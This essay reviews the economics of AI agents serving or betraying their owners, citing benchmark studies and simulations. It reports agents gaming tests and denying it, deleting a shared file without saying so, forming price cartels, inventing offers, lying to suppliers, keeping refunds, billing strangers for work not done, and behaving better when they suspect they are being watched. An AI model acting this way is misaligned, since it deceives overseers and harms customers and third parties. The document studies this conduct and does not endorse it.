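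The literature therefore neither predicts a disaster nor rules one out. Its list of what makes agents hard to manage is still useful, because AI eases some of those problems and worsens others. Owners can replace an AI agent quickly and can often record everything it does, which should reduce rents. But a record of a million steps is of limited use to an owner who can't tell whether the steps were sensible, and copies of one model may coordinate easily.

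### Instructions always have gaps

The owner didn't think of the land sale, so the manager's contract didn't cover it. Economists call such contracts incomplete, and training rewards have the same kind of gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard the gaps in rewards as routine, partly because designers don't know how to express some of what they want in a form a machine can learn.

People manage with incomplete contracts all the time because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a person who both earn a reward for each box they carry across a room. When a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't cover vases. The person's contract doesn't cover vases either, but she walks around the vase because she might have to pay for it, lose her job or get a bad reputation, and she would feel guilty.

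Listing those customs for the robot would be hopeless because they depend on the situation. If the boxes hold medical supplies for badly injured patients, perhaps nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need to be able to predict what the people around them would condemn, and to count that condemnation against an action.

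Today's language models can do much of the predicting. A model asked whether a worker should break a vase to save a few seconds will probably give a sensible answer, but it may not act on that answer when it does a task itself. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting what it had done.

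Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on a result about jobs with several parts. If an owner can measure only one part, rewarding it strongly pulls effort away from the rest, so she may do better with weaker rewards. A developer who trains an agent very hard on tests that a computer can score may be making the same mistake.

### When prices make neglect expensive

Prices may restrain an agent that customs don't influence. Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements studies this with a model of a whole economy in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026).

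In the model, each firm owns some AI capacity, and its agent divides that capacity between productive work and an unauthorised task. A software agent, for example, might spend computing power on passing its performance tests without delivering the software. The owner knows what the agent values but can't control how it uses the capacity. The agent tries to make *J* as large as possible:

*J* = *m*(*X*)Π(*A* − *b*) + *f*(*b*)

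- *A* is the firm's AI capacity and *b* is the part the agent diverts, so *A* − *b* is left for productive work.
- Π(*A* − *b*) is the profit the firm makes from that work.
- *X* is the total amount that all firms' agents divert. Diversion raises the chance of a common loss that hits every firm, for instance when trouble at one of them spreads through shared systems.
- *m*(*X*) is the share of profit that people can expect to keep, given that risk. If there is a 10% chance of losing half of all income, *m* is 0.95.
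- *f*(*b*) is the agent's score on the unauthorised task, which is worth nothing to the owner. Pinter sets it to ψ log(1 + *b*/*b*₀), where ψ is the weight the agent puts on the score and *b*₀ controls how quickly further diversion stops adding to it.

The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would add as much to its score as it would cost in expected profit:

*m* × marginal profit = ψ / (*b*₀ + *b*)

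Marginal profit is what one more unit of productive work would earn. If ψ and *b*₀ are both 1, the amount diverted is 1/(*m* × marginal profit) − 1.

| | Marginal profit | Share of profit kept (*m*) | Capacity diverted (*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of a common loss | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Some risk | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.11 |
| Same risk, productive work pays more | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

If the agent put less weight on the score, it might divert nothing. With the numbers in the first row, that happens when ψ is 0.5 or lower. An agent can therefore have a bad goal and never act on it, because it also values profit and would lose too much of it by acting.

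Price discipline works through marginal profit. When agents across the economy divert more capacity from productive work, firms have less useful AI for their staff to work with, so they want fewer staff, and wages fall until everyone has a job again. Cheaper labour and scarcer AI both make the next unit of productive AI work more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return to it. Prices soften a rise in diversion but don't reverse it, since marginal profit rises only because useful AI has become scarcer. Output, wages and profits all end up lower than if the agents had done their jobs.

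Shared risk, by contrast, encourages diversion. When agents divert more, a common loss becomes more likely, so people can expect to keep less of the profit. The agent's score doesn't fall, because a test it passes today still counts after the loss. Productive work therefore becomes less attractive relative to diversion, so agents divert more, which raises the risk again. This feedback would disappear if the loss reduced the score by the same proportion as profits.

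When the feedback is strong enough, the same economy can settle in either of two different states. Pinter gives an example in which a common loss would destroy 99% of output. If agents expect total diversion of about 3% of capacity, profits are worth pursuing, so they divert about 3%. If they expect 87%, they see little point in earning profits that will almost certainly disappear, so they divert 87%. Expectations of about 35% would also be self-fulfilling, but the slightest error would grow until the economy reached one of the other two states. Even the better state is dangerous, with roughly a 14% chance of the common loss, compared with about 99% in the worse one.

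Pinter chose those numbers to show what could happen. To get more realistic ones, he asked four language models, three times each, to assess an imaginary group of 10,000 software firms over one year. Their central estimates imply that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity and that the chance of a common loss is at most about 1.3%. Under these estimates, the economy has only one possible state, and shared risk adds almost nothing to diversion.

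These estimates are the opinions of language models, not measurements. The low diversion is mostly an assumption, because the models estimated how much agents would divert without any shared risk, and Pinter's equations then added a little to that amount. The models also suggested less likely scenarios, two of which imply a probability of common loss of about 68% and 83%.

Owners in the basic model can't limit diversion. Pinter also considers owners who can pay for checks, such as hidden tests that are harder to game. These checks reduce diversion, but less than each firm would expect. When every firm uses them, useful production grows and wages rise, which makes productive work less profitable. A single provider running the agents at many firms might divert more or less than separate agents would, because it would gain more from the lower wages that diversion causes but also bear more of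 the shared losses.

In Pinter's model, prices discipline an agent only if it values its firm's profits. They would not constrain an agent that cared only about its score. The model also leaves out the most familiar form of market discipline, taking one's business elsewhere, which Pinter suggests for further work.

### Choosing between biased advisers

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who can choose among several AI providers whose interests all differ from hers. They ask when she can do as well as she would with a provider that shared her interests completely. One of their examples is a doctor who consults AI models that favour particular companies' drugs.

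Suppose half of a doctor's patients do better on one drug and half do better on another. The right drug is worth 8 to a patient and the wrong one 6. Each drug's maker offers a model that scores a prescription by the patient's benefit, plus 3 if the drug is the maker's own. Left alone, each model would recommend its maker's drug to every patient, because 6 + 3 is more than 8. The doctor's patients would get 7 on average whichever model she used.

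Suppose the doctor uses the first maker's model. She never prescribes the second maker's drug, and that maker's measure of success averages 7. If the second maker offered honest advice, the doctor would switch to its model, half the patients would get its drug, and its measure would rise to 9.5. The first maker couldn't win her back, because no advice is better for her patients than honest advice. Competition between the makers therefore leaves the doctor with an honest model, although neither wanted to supply one.

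This works because the makers' biases offset each other. If you average their two measures of success, you get the patient's benefit plus 1.5 whichever drug the doctor prescribes, so the average ranks the drugs as she would. Collina and colleagues prove a general version. A user who tries the providers and then picks the one that serves her best does at most 2ε worse than she would with a fully aligned provider, if some weighted mix of the providers' interests is within ε of her own.

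The condition fails when all the providers have interests biased in the same direction. If the first maker owned both AI models, any mix of the providers' interests would favour its drug. Shopping agents could have a similar problem if every provider charged sellers a fee for each completed sale, as Meta plans to do with Muse. The providers would all prefer the shopper to buy something, so no mix of their interests would match those of a shopper who was better off keeping her money. A provider might still give honest advice to attract users, but that motive is missing from the model, where providers care only about what the user ends up doing.

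To see how often a mix might work, Collina and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 moral scenarios, then judge them again under 100 reworded versions of its instructions. Measured against the original judgements, the best weighted mix of the 100 had about half the error of the best single version. For predicting people's average film ratings, the best mix had about a quarter of the error. A simple average did badly, so the weights matter. These results suggest that the condition is plausible when models err in different ways, but they don't show that real providers compete as the theory requires.

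The theory also assumes that the user can work out how well each provider would serve her and then make perfect use of the advice she gets. It covers only one user, or many with identical interests. A follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), extends the result to users who want different things, provided that a similar condition holds and providers can tailor their models to each user. Neither version protects people who aren't users.

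### What buyers can see

Buyers can switch away from disloyal agents only if they can identify them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, makes such agents easier to identify. One of its tests measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Gray Swan lists Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. The other rates below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

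| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The models' results are very different, even within one company, with Google's two models at 8.0% and 62.8%. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the two worst models in the test, were also among the four that Pinter asked how much capacity agents would divert.

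A buyer would struggle to discover all this alone. Asking the agent may not help. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. Checking the work is slow. If an agent cheats on 0.8% of tasks, a buyer who carefully checks 100 of them has a 45% chance of finding no cheating. She would quickly notice an agent that cheated half the time, but would need a much larger sample to tell a cheating rate of 0.8% from one of 4.1% with any confidence.

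Public tests spread that cost over every buyer. According to InternetUA, most public data on the safety of AI models comes from the companies that make them, so independent results are an improvement. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass.

A single score doesn't show which agent is loyal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in a different test, GPT-6 Astra, an earlier relative of the model with the lowest cheating rate, took unauthorised actions more often than its predecessors. The institute ran that test with some of the model's safeguards switched off.

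Developers' own reports are harder to interpret. OpenAI has published accounts of its agents misbehaving, including their break-in at Hugging Face while looking for the answers to an evaluation. Buyers need this information, but counting published incidents would penalise companies for being open and reward those that kept quiet. Tests that apply to every company avoid this problem.

Whether buyers will pay for honesty also depends on what cheating costs them. Suppose a firm spends $20 fixing each task on which its agent cheats. If the rates in Gray Swan's test held for the firm's own work, moving from Grok 4.7 to GPT-6.2 Astra would save it about $10 a task, a strong reason to switch. Moving from Claude Fable 5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra would save 66 cents a task, which a small difference in price or ability could easily outweigh. The firm would save nothing by avoiding cheating that harms only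 others, as it did the team that lost its file.

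## How current models behave when told to beat their rivals

An agent that cheats may make money for its owner by winning sales or lowering costs at someone else's expense. If so, competition would favour agents that cheat. Several groups have looked for cheating by giving current models rivals to beat or money to make, then recording what the models did.

### Training on what an audience prefers

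In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models compete for an audience by writing sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, or social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, 20 simulated people read two competing messages, gave their thoughts and picked one. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played all the people, using a different short biography for each.

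The choices then became training data. In the simpler of two methods, the model learned to imitate the message that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. Both methods copied whatever won, as selection does. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

El and Zou report that 6.3% more sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, 4.9% more votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

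A 6.3% gain means the trained model won 56.3% of its contests against the untrained version, not that sales rose by 6.3%. The deception figures are relative increases in behavior that was usually rare. The paired figures for sales and elections also combine results from different models or training methods. The table shows matching results for the two models, both trained with text feedback.

| Setting | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
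|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Training on approval usually made the models less truthful, but they didn't always need to be less truthful to win. In a test set of 1,024 products, Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to about 27, which could easily be chance. Qwen's false social media posts rose from about 17 to about 49, which is much less likely to be chance. But Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, and Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain.

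Some of the falsehoods were small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product listing didn't mention the material. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78.

Both models have about 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. But neither the real nor the simulated audience received a product. A customer who pays for a silicone case and gets a plastic one can return it and leave a bad review, and a seller who learned from returns as well as sales might stop making the false claim. The experiment is a better guide to settings where people rarely find out that a message was false, as with many political claims.

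### Vending machines side by side

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents on long tasks, has models run a business. *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version of this test, in which a model gets $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email, sets prices and handles refund requests. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. Andon Labs tells the model that it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance" at the end.

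In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money, but Andon Labs scores each one on its own balance. A model can therefore gain by beating its rivals or by colluding with them at customers' expense.

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed at running a vending machine business against Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and an older Claude model. Inc. reports that it organised a price cartel and told a supplier about cheaper offers from other distributors, which Andon Labs says Claude invented. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, it also agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". Ruthlessness looked profitable at that point, since Claude averaged $8,017 in the solo test, compared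 with $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro and $3,591 for GPT-5.2.

Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better in May, though it earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it still joined cartels, but less often, and that the testers found none of the deception they had seen in earlier Claude models.

The improvement didn't carry over to Claude Fable 5, which Andon Labs tested in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* says that Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

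Fable 5 seems to have recognized that price-fixing was wrong. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* quotes it calling the practice "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but it then pursued the same end under the name "market stabilization". In one run it refused in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match the other machines' prices. Andon Labs suspects that the model's conduct depended less on what it thought was wrong than on what others could detect.

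### Eleven broken agreements

In July, Claude Opus 5 faced OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Each model knew that the others were AI systems but not which ones, because they all used human names. They could report one another to a "management" address. According to Сизов (2026), *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's story, management always replied that it might or might not act on the report, and never did.

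All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Once the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused it of manipulation but declined to report it. When Opus 5 then matched the $2.14 price, GPT-5.6 Sol asked management to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. At about the same time, Anthropic described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models, so a model can do well on its developer's tests and still break agreements when it has rivals.

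A count of broken agreements is a poor measure of harm, though, because customers gain when someone breaks a price floor. In the opening example, undercutting continued until the price reached the cost of production. Here two machines matched each other at $2.14, so customers paid 64 cents more than the drink had cost the seller.

Some news reports made this conduct look more profitable than it was. For instance, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished the contest with the highest average balance, $11,182, but that was its average in the solo test. In the Arena, Opus 5 came second to a model that had broken far fewer agreements.

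### September: no cartels, but lies to suppliers

Two months later, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 in six solo runs each and four Arena games against one another. Its report, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), states that none colluded. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always decided against it.

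All three lied to suppliers instead. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from or the model's written reasoning showed that it had invented the number.

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a different supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and claimed that a previous distributor had charged the resulting prices for months, although it had done business with that distributor for only about three weeks.

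GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to rivals, refused most refunds, and wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games, with an average balance of $10,530. Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094 and Grok 4.7 averaged $7,930.

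If developers corrected a fault that outsiders had publicised, the change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 looks like the domestication that Boudry and Friederich describe. Andon Labs' results don't show whether they did. If they did, the lies to suppliers show that correcting one kind of misconduct can leave others in place.

### Does misconduct pay?

If dishonesty were the way to win, the worst-behaved models should be at the top of the solo rankings. They aren't.

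| Model | Average balance, solo test | Conduct reported by Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined or proposed cartels in every Arena game |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |
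| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Invented rival offers, organised a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted prices accurately |

GPT-6 Astra leads Andon Labs' own leaderboard and, according to the company's September post, never lied. So the most profitable model in the test was also one of the best behaved. This is good evidence that a very capable agent doesn't have to lie to do well at this task. It is weaker evidence on whether Astra would have earned more by lying. Astra also didn't play in the September Arena games, where it would have met rivals that lied. And honesty towards suppliers is only one kind of good conduct. In the AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra took more unauthorised actions than its predecessors.

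Comparing different models can't separate the effects of honesty from those of ability. Claude Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 and did much worse, but its honesty may not be the reason. A post collected by Backlist points out that Anthropic's own account of Opus 4.8 lists another cause, a weakness in dealing with agents that try to exploit it.

A cleaner test would run the same model twice, once with and once without an enforced ban on lying. In the soda deal, for example, Opus 5.5 saved 35 cents a can after it lied, but nobody knows how the new supplier would have answered an honest request for $1.00.

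Collusion doesn't seem to have been very profitable either. Opus 5 averaged about $11,200 when it ran alone and about $7,000 in July's Arena contest, where it formed cartels. Sharing a location with two other machines would lower any operator's sales, so the cartels may have helped a little, but they fell far short of making up the difference.

The cost of running a model may matter more than its conduct. Andon Labs puts the fees for a simulated year at $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. After those fees, Astra's lead over Sol shrinks from about $1,090 to about $380. An owner with $810 to spend on fees could run seven machines with Sol or one with Astra. Selection could therefore spread Sol, the model that lies, because it is cheaper to run, even if its lies earn nothing.

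Lying also carries unusually little risk in the simulation, because management never intervenes in the Arena and there is no court or competition regulator. The results are therefore better evidence of how agents behave without enforcement than of how they would behave with it, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found a large difference between the two.

### Were the models only following orders?

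Vending-Bench tells agents only to make money, so one could say that these agents were loyal and the instruction is at fault. Commenters on Hacker News made a similar objection to the findings about Fable 5. One wrote that most of what Fable 5 did happens in business every day, and that the person running a model should decide how ethical it is.

This argument is somewhat convincing for haggling, because people often bluff about other offers and a supplier who doesn't believe them can refuse. It is weaker for price-fixing, which is a crime in the United States. An owner who asks for profit doesn't usually want to be prosecuted, so an agent that organises a cartel may be serving even a purely selfish owner badly.

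The instruction to win also can't fully explain the behavior. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol had the same goal, but only one of them lied. El and Zou's models became less truthful despite instructions to be truthful. A model's behavior under pressure to win depends on its training as well as its instructions, so developers have some room to improve it.

The small number of runs is harder to fix. A simulated year takes thousands of messages, and Andon Labs usually reports averages of five or six runs. Its leaderboard lists a margin of about $2,100 for Opus 5's average, so the $645 gap between Opus 5 and Grok 4.7 means very little.

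### Real money

Two experiments in late 2026 used real customers instead of simulated ones. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent so many unwanted emails that its email providers blocked it. It then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them so much spam that one complained publicly. Almost every agent spent most of its time idle, in one case for over 40 hours.

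The seven models earned nothing and cost their owners almost $3,200, mostly in computing fees. These losses don't show that fraud is unprofitable, because Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately, before anyone could be fooled into paying. The blocked emails are better evidence, because the providers enforced their spam rules within the three days without needing to know whether the sender was an AI.

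Andon Labs set stricter rules for its own test, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench). It gave three models five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, a bank account and no human help running them. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that the models couldn't contact strangers to sell to them, and had to give refunds easily, deliver within 24 hours and offer something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

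All 15 lost money. The ranges below come from the results for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing as little as possible. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. It had concluded that inactivity was the most profitable strategy, which 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) attributes more to pessimism than to data. Claude Fable 5.2 made nearly all the sales, mainly of funeral programmes and reports that builders need for energy permits, but its advertising cost more than it brought in. These losses don't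 include computing costs.

The worst conduct was mild compared with the fake invoices. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false date. Andon Labs' ban on contacting strangers ruled out the spam that Bottleneck Labs saw. This fits the view that rules strongly influence how models behave, but the two tests used different models, so they can't show how much of the difference came from the rules.

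Neither test can yet show whether a market rewards misconduct, because no agent made a profit. An agent that loses money is a poor candidate for copying, whether or not it is honest. This may change soon, as Andon Labs thinks the leading models are getting close to running a profitable business alone. Repeating MMM-Bench with profitable agents would give much better evidence of which behavior the market selects for.

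### When a model recognises the test

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in the solo vending test, apparently in part because it recognized the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that it remembered the research paper behind the benchmark, including that each product had a set sensitivity to price. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went out of business, and it took customers' complaints for exam questions. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

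The model's suspicions were partly correct, since Andon Labs builds dishonest suppliers, bankruptcies and refund demands into the test. But the result is hard to interpret, because the low score may reflect excessive caution during a test rather than poor business sense, and any good conduct in the same run might disappear if the model thought nobody was grading it.

Recognizing a simulation can also make a model behave worse. A model that thinks it is playing a game may lie more freely than it would to a real supplier, much as people bluff at poker. Fable 5's remark about price-fixing "even in a simulation" suggests that it had considered that it might be in one, and it went ahead. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes the better-behaved Opus 4.8 as "scared of getting caught". If that is why it behaved well, its good behavior depends on believing that someone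 is watching.

Testing models in real businesses avoids much of this problem, but testers can't rerun a week of trading with one thing changed. It can also be expensive. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that a Gemini model lost $6,000 running a café in Stockholm before a GPT model replaced it. As a compromise, Andon Labs makes "digital clones", simulations that start from a copy of a real business. A clone should be harder for a model to recognise than a standard test, and testers can run it many times. For example, they could run the same agent in the same café with and without a penalty for lying, and measure how much money honesty costs.

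## Whether loyal agents leave other people worse off

Agents can also cost people money without lying, cheating or disobeying anyone. In July's vending contest, the models agreed on a minimum price in writing. Sellers can reach the same result through tacit collusion, in which they only watch each other's prices and make no agreement that a prosecutor could find or the law could ban. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that US law has relied for well over a century on banning secret deals and trusting that fair prices will follow.

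### How two sellers can collude without talking

Two petrol stations face each other across a road. Their daily profits depend on both prices.

| | First station's profit | Second station's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge a low price | 100 | 100 |
| Both charge a high price | 180 | 180 |
| First high, second low | 40 | 250 |

If the two stations competed for only one day, each would earn more by charging the low price, whatever the other charged. But they compete every day. A station that undercuts a high price gains 70 on the first day, and if its rival then cuts its price too and keeps it low, the first station loses 80 every day after that. An agent told to maximise long-run profit therefore has a good reason to keep its price high.

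The agent's reason to keep its price high is stronger the more it cares about the future and the more easily its rival can catch it undercutting. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for this. With the numbers above, the high price can last if the agent values each day at least 47% as much as the day before. If the rival had only a one-in-four chance of noticing an undercut, the minimum would be 78%.

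Researchers measure the result with an index that is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn what a monopolist would. If a monopolist who owned both stations could make 200 at each, the two stations charging the high price score 0.8:

(180 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.8

The index measures profit, not what drivers pay, so a low index doesn't always mean low prices. If the stations charged so much that people stopped driving, profits would collapse and the index would fall below 0, but drivers would be worse off than under a monopoly.

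### From trial and error to language models

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that fairly simple software can learn to collude. Their sellers used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a running estimate of what each price earns in each situation, usually picks the best one, and occasionally experiments. Although nobody told the programs to collude, they settled on prices far above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level. When one seller undercut the other, the other cut its own price for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again. Calvano and colleagues argue that this punishment distinguishes collusion from a failure to find a better price. Collusion weakened with three or four sellers but remained substantial.

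The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning. A shop that changed its prices every hour would take more than eleven years to complete the first 100,000.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarises a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose when both stations in a local pair had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software had just been better at judging demand, a lone adopter should have gained too. The extra profit therefore probably came from the way the two stations' software interacted, though firms rarely reveal enough about their programs for anyone to check.

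Language models can reach high prices without a long wait. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put them in the same simulated market with a plain instruction to maximise long-run profit. The instruction didn't mention price wars or retaliation, and the agents didn't know that their rivals were software. They quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. An August 2026 update of the study finds the same with GPT-5.2.

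Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions had a large effect on profits. One set of instructions repeated that long-run profit was what mattered, and another mentioned that a lower price could bring in more sales. Prices were high with both, but the first brought profits close to the monopoly level. To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound some simulations and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another run. The agent then charged substantially more. An owner could therefore raise what the public pays by adding a sentence about the long run, without thinking about collusion.

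### Does it help if sellers use different models?

In most of these experiments, every seller used the same software. Real shops buy their software from different suppliers, and their agents might find it harder to interpret one another's behavior.

Lee tested this in September 2026 with four sellers, using the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, each set to reason as little as possible. The agents could see past prices but couldn't communicate. Lee ran each of 11 combinations 20 times, for 200 rounds per run, and measured the last 50 rounds. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The last column shows how well buyers did, where 1 is the competitive outcome and 0 is monopoly.

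| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Buyers' index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 0.32 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.69 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.94 |

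The index is misleading in the GPT row. GPT's prices drifted upwards and never settled, so buyers did worse than under a monopoly and the owners made less than they would have by competing. Something similar happened in four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, where prices stayed at 3.00 because every agent had opened there. The agents were trying to serve their owners and described this as a stable cooperative arrangement, but each earned less than half the competitive profit, and buyers didn't benefit either.

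Mixing models didn't reliably help buyers. The mixed markets averaged 0.31 on the index and the others 0.40, a gap that could easily be chance. Which models are in the mix seems to matter more. Gemini set higher opening prices than the rest, and after about 30 rounds both Gemini and Claude nearly stopped changing their prices, so the market stayed near the level it had reached. The evidence on any one combination is thin, because Lee compared seven of them and most of the differences wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for that many tests. The clearest drop came in the market with one of each model.

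When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini held prices up but DeepSeek's owners gained more. Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and this six-cent difference shifted profit to DeepSeek's owners worth about a quarter of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Once a market had settled, Gemini cut its price in response to only 22% of new undercuts.

That leniency makes me-too pricing look fragile. If three sellers charge the monopoly price, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round by dropping its price to 1.50. An agent that worked harder for its owner might try this, and selection would favour that agent if its rivals didn't react. But Lee's 22% covers all undercuts of one cent or more, so it isn't a good guide to how rivals would respond to one this large.

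The problem persists with stronger models. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) ran markets of two and three sellers in which every seller used the same model and reasoned step by step before setting a price.

| Model | Index with two sellers | Index with three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

Most of the small open models in the same test competed so hard that they earned less than the competitive profit. Adding a third seller cut the index by at least half for all three commercial models. But Lee and Park ran each model only six times with three sellers, and the results varied a lot between runs, so the sizes of these drops are rough estimates.

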